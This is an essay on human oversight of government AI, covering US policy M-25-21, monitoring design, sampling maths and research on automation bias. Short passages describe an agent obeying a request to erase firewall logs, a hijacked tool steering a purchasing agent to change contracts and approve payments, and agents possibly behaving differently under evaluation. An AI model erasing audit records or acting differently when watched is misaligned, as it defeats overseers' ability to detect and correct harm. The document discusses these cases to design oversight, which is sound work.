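A more serious objection is that these numbers suit only one use. The Office of Management and Budget has to write rules for medical devices, border checks and job applications, and 20 cases a day would make no sense for most of them. The word "suitable" lets one sentence cover them all. The office could keep that flexibility by letting agencies set the numbers, but require each impact assessment to state who oversees the system, when they do it, and what information, power and time they have. An agency could still set itself easy limits, but an official would have to sign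 for them and an auditor could hold the agency to them.

The wording of the American clause may soon affect military and intelligence agencies as well as civilian ones. In the June memorandum, the White House ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems, to be as consistent as appropriate with rules such as M-25-21. If the new policy includes the oversight clause unchanged, those agencies will also have to decide for themselves what "suitable" means.

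## How on-the-loop supervision works in operation

An official on the loop sees only what the agency has arranged to record and measure, whereas a caseworker who approves each letter can catch a mistake by reading the file. The official also needs a way to stop the system and undo what it has already done.

For American agencies, much of this work falls under ongoing monitoring, one of the seven minimum practices. The Office of Management and Budget requires testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after launch, and changes in its data or the context of use. But the memorandum sets no review interval, sample size or error limit, so an agency could claim to comply whether it reviewed its model daily or once a year.

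### Limits and logs

The agency starts by listing the data the system may read, the actions it may take and how often it may take them. Engineers turn the list into software controls that block everything else. The benefits model might be allowed to read claims and create up to 300 letters a day, but have no access to the payment system. It normally flags about 192 claims a day, so the cap would rarely matter. But if a fault made it flag 20,000 claims overnight, only 300 letters would go out.

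Limits on what an AI agent can access fail when they are too broad or out of date. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe both problems in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Organisations often grant wide access for convenience, or check permissions only when the software starts, which lets an attacker exploit an approval that should have expired. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that access controls are more reliable than written instructions to a model. For example, a model with no access to a payment system cannot misuse it, regardless of its instructions.

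The log should record each claim's inputs, the model version, the output, the resulting action and any human intervention. An investigator can then reconstruct one decision and find every other claim the system handled the same way. If the log leaves out the model version, the agency may not be able to tell which letters came from a faulty update.

A log is also useless if the system can erase it. The five countries' agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

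### Performance measures and samples

Officials can follow the system's performance through figures drawn from the log and later outcomes, such as the number of flags per day, the share of flags that are right, and the differences between groups of claimants. The number of flags is available the same evening, but finding out whether they were right takes longer, so agencies are tempted to use a more convenient figure.

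Suppose the flag alone triggers the repayment letter, and the agency treats every undisputed letter as correct. If one in five of the 4,950 people wrongly billed each month objects, the agency will count 990 errors among 5,750 letters and conclude that 83% were right, when only 13.9% were.

Random sampling gives a better estimate of the error rate. A reviewer checks randomly chosen claims against the original records, which also provides examples for the engineers. Even if practice had cut each check from 20 minutes to 15, reading all 5,750 flags would take about 1,440 hours a month, while checking a sample of 300 claims would take 75 hours.

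The sample should come from all 100,000 claims, because a sample of flagged claims can't reveal the overpayments that the model missed. If a fault affects a share *q* of claims, the chance that a random sample of *n* claims contains no affected claim is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A reviewer who checks 300 claims has about a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of claims, but about a 74% chance of missing one that affects 0.1%. The rarer fault would still harm 100 people a month. To cut the chance of missing it to 5%, the reviewer would need to check about 3,000 claims, which would take 750 hours. Checking 300 claims a month would take ten months to reach the same confidence, and by then the fault would have affected about 1,000 people.

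Targeted samples can find rare faults in much less time. Suppose the 0.1% fault affects only people paid fortnightly, who make 2% of claims. Within that group, 5% of claims are faulty, so a sample of 60 misses the fault about 5% of the time and takes 15 hours. But someone first has to suspect that fortnightly pay is the problem, so the agency still needs a general sample for faults that nobody expects.

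These calculations also assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer recognises only seven in ten, the chance of missing the 1% fault rises from 5% to 12%.

### Alert thresholds and the authority to stop

An alert threshold is the level of a measure at which someone must act. Suppose an employer's new payroll software reports some wages twice, and the model starts flagging 8% of correct claims instead of 5%. The total number of flags would rise from about 192 a day to 291. An alert set at 250 would go off on the first day, probably weeks before the first claimants objected. The alert would miss a fault that changed which people were flagged but not how many, and that fault could be found only by checking a sample.

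A threshold can also be too sensitive. If a dashboard tracks 40 measures and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm each day, staff will see at least one on most days and may learn to ignore alerts. IMDA suggests deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. For example, staff could review minor alerts at a scheduled time, while a serious one would halt the system until a person had assessed it.

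The person who receives a serious alert needs the evidence behind it and the authority to stop the system without asking permission. That authority is weak if only the programme director has it and nobody covers at weekends. The log should record the decision to stop or continue, with the reasons. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but it doesn't specify who decides or how quickly.

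Delay matters because the system keeps acting while officials investigate. Let *r* be the number of wrongful letters a day, *D* the days needed to detect the problem, *S* the days needed to stop the system, and *H* the days for which the agency holds each letter before posting it. Then:

wrongful letters posted = *r* × (*D* + *S* − *H*), or zero if *H* is at least *D* + *S*

The model produces 4,950 false flags a month, or 165 a day.

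| Days to detect | Days to stop | Days each letter is held | Wrongful letters posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0 | 2,475 |
| 14 | 1 | 7 | 1,320 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 495 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

Faster detection helps far more here than a faster shutdown. Cutting detection time from 14 days to two would prevent 1,980 wrongful letters, while cutting the time to stop from a day to an hour would prevent about 158. The hold works only if the stop order also covers letters still waiting to be sent.

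### Fail-safes, reversal and restart

A fail-safe responds to a stop command, a malfunction or a lost connection by putting the system into a safe state that the agency chose beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that AI agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a human by default. For a system that sends repayment letters, the safe state is to hold the letters. Stopping a system that pays benefits could leave people without food, so continuing the last approved payment may be safer.

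A fail-safe may cover only part of a process. Switching off the model does not recall letters from an outside printer or cancel deductions that the payment system has already scheduled. The agency also needs staff who can take over, and IMDA warns that people who rely on agents may forget how to do critical work by hand.

To reverse the system's decisions, an agency first uses the log to list everyone affected. It should then correct their records, refund them and send each person an explanation. Engineers can restore an earlier version of the software quickly, but this does not return anyone's money. In the 15-day example, the agency would have sent about 2,875 letters, of which 2,475 were wrong. Checking all the letters would take about 719 hours, so it would be fairer to withdraw every letter at once and reissue the 400 correct ones after checking.

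Agencies can also go wrong by reversing only the decisions people complain about. OMB's monitoring practice requires "appropriate mitigations" but doesn't expressly tell an agency to find and correct earlier decisions. Its appeals practice gives people access to a human review, which is little use to a claimant who assumes a debt letter is right and pays. By the time an agency reverses a decision, it also can't undo some of the harm, for instance if a claimant has taken out an expensive loan to repay a debt that never existed.

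Before a restart, the responsible official needs to know what caused the fault and see new test results for the repaired system. A repair can be what OMB calls a significant modification, so the agency can't rely only on the tests it ran before launch. The official then decides whether to restart and under what limits.

A three-week stop would leave about 4,000 flags waiting, and this backlog will create pressure to restart early. The agency could begin with caseworkers approving every letter, then let the system send a small share without approval if the samples are good. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages like this and reducing it again after failures.

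### What changes with AI agents

The benefits model performs one task on each claim, but an agent might read the file, request wage records from an employer, calculate the debt, write the letter and arrange deductions. The OECD paper *Governing with agentic AI* argues that such agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to govern them.

Errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Some errors will be harmless, but a wrong wage record at the second step could make the calculation, the letter and the deductions wrong too.

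Reviewers who check only an agent's finished work can also miss problems in how it was done. IMDA describes a trial in which Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. Its reasoning log showed that it sometimes classified the details as relevant or assumed that it had to use everything it had received. A reviewer who checked only whether the form was complete could have approved these applications.

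Reasoning logs may not faithfully explain what a model did, as IMDA also notes, so the agency should also log the files an agent opens and the tools it uses. Even an accurate list of actions may not reveal an attack. The five countries' agencies describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then exploits the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log attributes everything to a trusted agent, so nobody receives an alert.

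Agents can also undermine random sampling, which works only if the chosen cases resemble the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation. An agency can reduce this risk by choosing its sample after the agent has finished the work.

With so many steps, requiring approval for particular actions makes more sense than requiring it for every step. Singapore's framework has taken this approach since its launch in January, which the country's digital ministry announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the current version, IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. It recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent data deletion and sending messages. If nobody is available to approve such an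 action, the system should refuse it.

The five countries' agencies similarly recommend human approval before high-impact actions, and say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. But they go further than Singapore by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that demands money from benefit claimants.

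Australian agencies have received differing but compatible advice on overseeing AI agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's guidance on agentic AI gives a human on the loop as an example of suitable oversight, but also calls for approvals at defined decision points. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor agents' actions. An agency could follow both by monitoring an agent as it sorts incoming mail and requiring approval before it changes a claimant's record.

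Smaller governments may struggle to build all these controls. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), written for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, advises state and local agencies on tools such as chatbots that help people apply for benefits. Its principles include clear ownership, measures of success and an accessible audit trail. It accepts that early projects and small teams may not meet every goal, and asks them to record what they can't address, explain why and plan to close the gaps. This is realistic for a missing dashboard, but it would not justify launching an agent that nobody has the authority to stop.

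### The staffing argument

The main practical argument for moving people out of the loop is that agencies no longer have enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a disagreement between two American officials at a conference in Washington on 21 October. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

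Under Rojas's conditions, agents would have minimal privileges and a minimal role. They would run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The department would also monitor its networks and tools continuously.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop. He argued that AI already poses a real threat to security, and compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

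Rojas is right about the staff time required, and Phogat's point about responsibility doesn't provide the extra staff. If a caseworker has 140 hours a month for reading claims, the benefits agency needs more than ten caseworkers to check every flag, but only about half of one caseworker's time to check a sample of 300.

But the conditions Rojas listed are mostly security controls. They would limit the damage from a hijacked agent but wouldn't help the agency determine whether a claimant really owes money. Staff cuts also weaken monitoring, because an agency with too few staff to approve letters may also have too few to investigate alerts, test repairs, contact the people affected and withdraw letters.

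Sampling flags instead of reading every one can also shift work onto the public. It would save the agency about 1,365 hours a month. But if each of the 2,475 people wrongly billed in the 15-day example took two hours to dispute the demand, they would spend 4,950 hours in total.

An agency in this position could also flag fewer claims. Five caseworkers could check about 2,800 flags a month, so the agency could raise the model's threshold until only the 2,800 most suspicious claims were flagged. The agency would probably miss some overpayments, but a caseworker would still read the file before anyone received a demand.

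### When monitoring can replace approval

Moving to on-the-loop supervision is easiest to defend when mistakes do little harm, come to light quickly and are easy to undo. IMDA includes a case study from Dayos, a software company that uses its own AI agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

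The case study is the company's own account of a product it sells, but the division is sensible. An employee whose password reset fails will notice immediately and ask again, but a benefits claimant may not know how the agency calculated an overpayment and may pay a false demand without questioning it. An agency that copied the 60% figure without considering this difference would automate decisions that Dayos would probably have given to a person.

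Agencies may also argue that approval adds nothing because reviewers almost never reject the system's output. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but it could equally mean that the system is nearly always right. A separate team has to recheck approved cases against the original records to find out which. If the approvals are sound, the agency has some evidence that it can do without the reviewers. If caseworkers are rejecting 2% of flags when 86% are false, the agency needs to fix the review, and removing the caseworkers would not help claimants.

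The benefits agency has good reason to monitor the 94,250 claims a month that the model does not flag. Reading them all would take more than 23,500 hours, and the agency bears most of the cost of a missed overpayment. It could pay these claims automatically, check a random sample and later recover overpayments from people who can afford to repay.

The agency has no such case for the repayment letters, because most of the present model's flags are wrong. A much better model might flag only 0.02% of correct claims, producing about 20 false flags a month alongside 800 real overpayments. Automatic letters would then be far safer, but a caseworker could also check all 820 flags in about 205 hours, so the agency would have much less reason to stop checking them.

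## Whether human overseers catch the errors

A caseworker who reviews the benefits model's flags protects claimants only by rejecting the wrong ones. The model produces 4,950 false flags a month. If caseworkers reject a share *c* of them, then:

wrongful letters = 4,950 × (1 − *c*)

Even if caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, 1,980 people a month would still receive a demand for money they do not owe. The table assumes that caseworkers also approve all 800 real overpayments.

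| False flags that caseworkers reject | Wrongful letters a month | All letters a month | Share of letters that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,950 | 5,750 | 86% |
| 60% | 1,980 | 2,780 | 71% |
| 90% | 495 | 1,295 | 38% |
| 99% | 50 | 850 | 6% |

If the agency's board allowed no more than 5% of letters to be wrong, caseworkers would have to reject over 99% of the false flags. A better model that halved the number of false flags would help as much as raising the rejection rate from 60% to 80%. Either change would leave 990 wrongful letters. With the present model and a 60% rejection rate, adding a second caseworker who caught 60% of the first one's mistakes would leave 792, but two people who read the same misleading summary will often make the same mistake.

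### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that governments had come to rely on human review without checking whether it works. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the main principle in each:

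- Twenty restrict decisions that software makes "solely" by itself, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive is one, and the ten documents on risk-scoring tools are in the same group.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input, which generally means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other information.

The counts are a rough guide to what lawmakers prefer. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following academic and news coverage, so they are not a random sample. Nine of the twenty in the first group are national laws that put the GDPR into effect, so they partly repeat a single decision. The survey also predates M-25-21 and the final text of the EU's AI Act.

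Green objected to each approach. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and he cited research in which people followed bad advice and overrode good advice. As for "meaningful" input, reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the system. In some studies, explanations meant to help people understand the system made them trust its wrong recommendations more.

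He concluded more broadly that the "vast majority" of research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Much of that research concerns automation bias, which can produce two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by approving a false flag.

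Green notes that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. Green also notes that American judges often detained defendants whom a risk tool would have released, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The difference by race is hard to defend. But a judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may be less willing to take risks, so the detention figures alone don't prove that judges are bad at spotting errors.

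Green also argued that checking a prediction is harder than making one. Agencies buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The argument is good for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because nobody can look up the answer. It is weaker for the benefits model, because any overpayment has already happened and a caseworker with the wage records can usually confirm it.

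However, people who can check may not do so. Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where people can also, in principle, find the right answer.

### Child-welfare screeners who saw faulty scores

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave staff on its child-protection hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. Staff then decided whether to send an investigator. The tool labelled some high-risk calls "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated.

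The tool did not always retrieve the county's records correctly, and sometimes read a zero where a family had a history, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls.

Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the calls that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, up from 58% before.

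They were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

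Staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake. For lower scores, overestimates made no clear difference to what staff did. These much less encouraging results are the closer comparison for the benefits model, whose false flags are also overestimates.

The 57% is not an error rate, though, so an agency can't use it to predict how often its own caseworkers would approve false flags. The recalculated score was still only the tool's estimate, and a family with a lower score might have needed a visit for reasons the caller gave.

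De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested several reasons why the staff did well. The staff heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which were right even when the tool had misread them. They also had time to look, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study looked back at decisions already made, so it could not separate these causes. If the records had been wrong, the staff and the tool might have made the same mistake. Staff hired after 2016 might rely on the score more because they had never worked without it.

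Green acknowledged the Allegheny result but also cited other research in which a system's errors made experts' judgments worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. The Allegheny study shows that Green's conclusion has exceptions, but it covers only one office and its data end in December 2017.

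### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs, and the researchers chose what advice participants received.

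The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had.

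The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore described the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

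Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. The professionals favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality. Their own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

The Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first conclusion, but the second is harder to assess because there was no group in which the AI chose alone. The professionals departed from its advice so often that they may well have reduced the effect of its bias, though they did not remove it.

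The pay also matters because most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, so rejecting discriminatory advice tended to cost them money. In the experiment, they faced no law against discrimination and no rejected applicant who could complain. Real recruiters face both, but the 13 participants who were interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker whose managers want more repayments may behave the same way.

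### Too much trust and too little

Newer work has also found that people both follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, so they don't mean that the public caught 91% of the errors.

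In the benefits office, approving a false flag harms a claimant, while rejecting a real one costs the agency money. A caseworker who rejected every flag out of distrust for the model would be right 86% of the time and would send no wrongful letters, but the agency would then have no use for the model.

If a much better model raised only about 20 false flags among its 820 a month, caseworkers would rarely see one and might stop looking for errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who made judgments with help from an AI system that was usually but not always right. It found that giving them useful assistance was not easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of research on advanced AI, describes automation bias as a continuing problem with newer AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for their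 decisions.

There is therefore no general figure for *c*, so each agency has to measure its own, and counting rejections is not enough. Suppose caseworkers reject 60% of false flags and 10% of real ones, which comes to 53% of all flags. Someone who rejected flags at random could have the same rejection rate, but would let through about 2,320 false flags instead of 1,980 and reject 424 real overpayments instead of 80. To distinguish careful review from random rejection, a separate team has to recheck samples of both approved and rejected flags.

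### What good review depends on

Independent information is probably the most important condition for catching errors. The Allegheny staff could correct a faulty score because they had the call and the original records. If the benefits agency's screen shows only a summary written by the same software, a caseworker has nothing to compare it with.

Time matters because checking the records takes longer than accepting the flag. Earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed found that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a system. A manager who gives caseworkers 30 seconds per claim makes it very unlikely that they will open the file.

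The evidence on whether expertise helps people catch errors is mixed. The Allegheny staff benefited from their experience, but the dermatologists' results suggest that automation bias affects experts too. Even an experienced caseworker still has to form a view of the claim before the model's output influences them. Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

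This is difficult in the benefits office because caseworkers see only the claims the model has flagged. The agency could mix in unflagged claims without telling caseworkers which were which. Adding as many unflagged claims as flagged ones would take about 1,900 more hours a month, so the agency might do this for only one small team. It could then compare that team's decisions with everyone else's to learn how much the flag itself influences caseworkers.

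Caseworkers also need to find out whether they were right. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed complained that they got no feedback on their performance or the AI's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. In many offices, the person who approves a repayment letter never hears that a claimant appealed and won. The agency could send each caseworker the results of the monthly recheck, including the record that should have settled the claim.

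A penalty for overriding can undermine human oversight. In Allegheny, staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" call uninvestigated, yet they investigated only two-thirds of those calls. This small obstacle evidently did not stop them from overriding, although the study can't show how many more calls they would have left uninvestigated without it.

*Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for decisions examine them more thoroughly, and suggests that direct contact with those affected might encourage this. But the effect depends on which errors they have to answer for. If a manager questions every missed overpayment and never looks at wrongful letters, the safest choice for a caseworker is to approve the flag.

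### Whether training helps

M-25-21 requires training for operators of high-impact AI, but research gives only modest support for relying on that training. According to Green, earlier studies found that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify a system's output. He listed operator training among the measures that researchers still needed to evaluate.

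The West Point cadets followed incorrect advice less than half as often as the public, but the difference may not be due to training. People were not randomly assigned to become cadets, and students selected by an academy will differ from the public in age, education and much else. *What is Human in Judgment?* also notes that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not seem to make them more willing to follow good advice.

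The Allegheny staff had learned to decide cases from the original data, without any score, which is a different kind of training from a course on how to use a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether later recruits would need to be taught to do the same. This suggests that the benefits agency could have new caseworkers decide claims from wage records for some months before they see a flag. A course on the model's screens and risk scores would satisfy M-25-21 more directly but might do less to help caseworkers find errors.

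None of these studies tests the training that American agencies now give. An agency could test its own by training a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers this month and the rest next month, then rechecking the flags that both groups decide in between. It would need about 360 false flags in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 70% in the share that caseworkers reject.

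One caseworker reads that many in a month, but one person's habits are not enough to test the course. The agency would need several people in each group, and with only 14 caseworkers, it might have to repeat the comparison or join with another office. This would still cost little compared with training every operator for years without knowing whether the course works.

### People who monitor

Nearly all this evidence concerns people who review one case at a time. Green limited his survey to human judgment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, so his conclusions do not directly apply to an official who watches a dashboard.

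The closest evidence is older and comes mostly from other kinds of automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and other monitoring tasks have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. An official on the loop could easily make the same error of omission when a fault triggers no alert.

Supervision may also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their earlier habits. Those judges were deciding cases rather than monitoring, but an official who checks the figures carefully in the first month might also become less careful later, which a single test at launch would not detect.

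Supervising AI agents differs even more from the conditions that researchers have studied. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier, which sorts cases and gives a person its output. The Allegheny tool and the Joint Research Centre's advisers both fit this description, but an agent that works through many steps does not.

The evidence on case review is more relevant to officials who check random samples, because they need the same independent records and time as any other caseworker. An agency can also test its monitors directly by having engineers put a known fault into a copy of the system that sends no letters, then measuring how long the monitors take to notice.

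### Whether the requirement protects bad tools

Green's second objection is that a requirement for human review makes flawed tools look safe. A court or minister who has doubts about a tool can approve it on condition that a person makes the final decision. If that person can't catch the tool's errors, the tool goes into use even though the doubts were justified.

Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objected that the scores have no purpose if they aren't allowed to change any sentence, and that using them to change sentences needs a better justification than the judge's discretion.

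This is a strong point, and it applies to American agencies that keep a tool out of the high-impact category on the grounds that their officials would have reached the same decision without it. If that is true of every case, the agency has to explain what the tool is for. The tool may save time without changing results, but then the agency should be able to show that the results are the same.

The requirement can also shift blame from the people who choose a tool to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the technology, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to use such a tool. The investigators were still at fault for relying on it, and Green accepts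 that operators should bear some accountability.

These examples show officials and judges citing human review to defend a tool, but they do not show that anyone would have given up the tool without that defence. An agency under pressure to save money might have used it with no review at all, which could have been worse.

Green added that even perfect reviewers would lend legitimacy to tools that are unjust when they work as intended, and he gave facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. This objection is separate from the concern about errors, which people who accept such tools may still have. Experiments on reviewers cannot settle the objection, because someone who thinks the police should not be able to identify every face in a crowd will not be reassured by evidence that officers catch the false matches.

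### Green's alternative

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify a tool before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first ask whether the use would be unacceptable even with safeguards. If not, it would assess how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, based on rigorous testing and access to its code and data. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should make the decision without it. A trustworthy tool could make most of the decisions that need little discretion. In other cases, people would normally decide alone unless research showed that the tool improved their decisions.

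The benefits model would probably be in one of those remaining combinations. Deciding whether someone was overpaid takes little discretion, but a model whose flags are mostly wrong is hardly trustworthy. The agency would therefore have to show that caseworkers decide better with the model than without it. None of the policies in Green's survey required agencies to test people and the algorithm together before launch. M-25-21 does require testing for real-world outcomes. Since caseworkers affect those outcomes, an agency could treat this duty as covering them too, and it would be wise to do so.

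Green suggested testing first with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the tool. The laboratory stage calls for caution because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of child abuse. The benefits agency could make its trial more realistic by having caseworkers decide real flagged claims and holding every letter until a second team had checked the file.

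Green would presume that human oversight does not work until an agency proves otherwise, which is also open to dispute. This presumption protects people from a bad tool, but it also keeps the existing process in place, however many mistakes staff make without the tool. A fair test would count those mistakes too.

In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's local model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposed a version of the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and justifies its final version. This procedure is weaker than the Cambridge system because the agency makes the final decision itself,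 although courts can review how it responded to the comments.

Public approval would make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame a caseworker for a tool they had defended in public. It might do less for accuracy, because a council can reject a tool because it dislikes the vendor, or approve a harsh one because benefit claimants are unpopular. American agencies reported about 430 high-impact uses for 2025, so a full public procedure for each would also be slow, and it would give officials another reason to avoid labelling a use high-impact. Testing caseworkers and the model together would be useful even without the public vote, because the agency would learn how many of the 4,950 false flags its staff reject.

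## Enforcement inside government: deadlines, waivers, audits and shutdown

M-25-21 sets no fine, budget cut or other penalty for an agency that misses a deadline or skips a required practice. The Office of Management and Budget relies mostly on publicity and on reports that agencies write about themselves. The one strong sanction is that an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, but the agency has to enforce this itself.

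### Who checks each duty

Every two years until 2036, each agency must send OMB a plan for complying with M-25-21 and post it on its website. OMB supplies a template. The 2025 plans were due by 30 September. FedScoop reporters could find neither a plan nor the separate AI strategy for nine of about two dozen major agencies (*Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, 2025). NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when reporters asked. If an agency posts nothing, OMB can ask for the plan and the press can report that it is missing, but M-25-21 provides for nothing further.

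The use case inventory is more useful to outsiders because it lists what an agency already runs. The Chief AI Officer maintains it, and the agency submits it to OMB and publishes a version at least once a year. OMB sees only what the agency submits, so it may not notice a missing tool. Entries can also be wrong. The Department of Homeland Security reviews uses before adding them to its inventory but does not confirm that they are AI, according to GAO findings reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*.

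A yearly inventory can also be more than a year out of date. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked its offices for entries on 2 September 2025 and published the inventory in January 2026. A tool launched on 3 September 2025 would miss that inventory and, on the same timetable, first appear in public about 16 months later. If the benefits model sent its letters automatically, it would send about 79,200 wrongful demands in those 16 months.

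Britain ties its algorithmic transparency records to its digital spending controls, so an official can ask for a record while the department still needs approval to spend. M-25-21 has no such check. The British check does not help when a supplier adds AI to software that the department already owns.

The number of published records in Britain and the United States does not show how many AI tools went undeclared. Someone would have to search contracts, spending and software logs to find them.

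American agencies must also be ready to show OMB how they have carried out the minimum practices, whether in "periodic accountability reviews", with the annual inventory or on request. OMB sets no timetable for the reviews and doesn't commit to publishing the results. If OMB never asks, an agency's files can stay incomplete. OMB helps prepare the President's budget, so its staff could question the funding of an agency that ignored the rules, but M-25-21 does not link compliance to funding.

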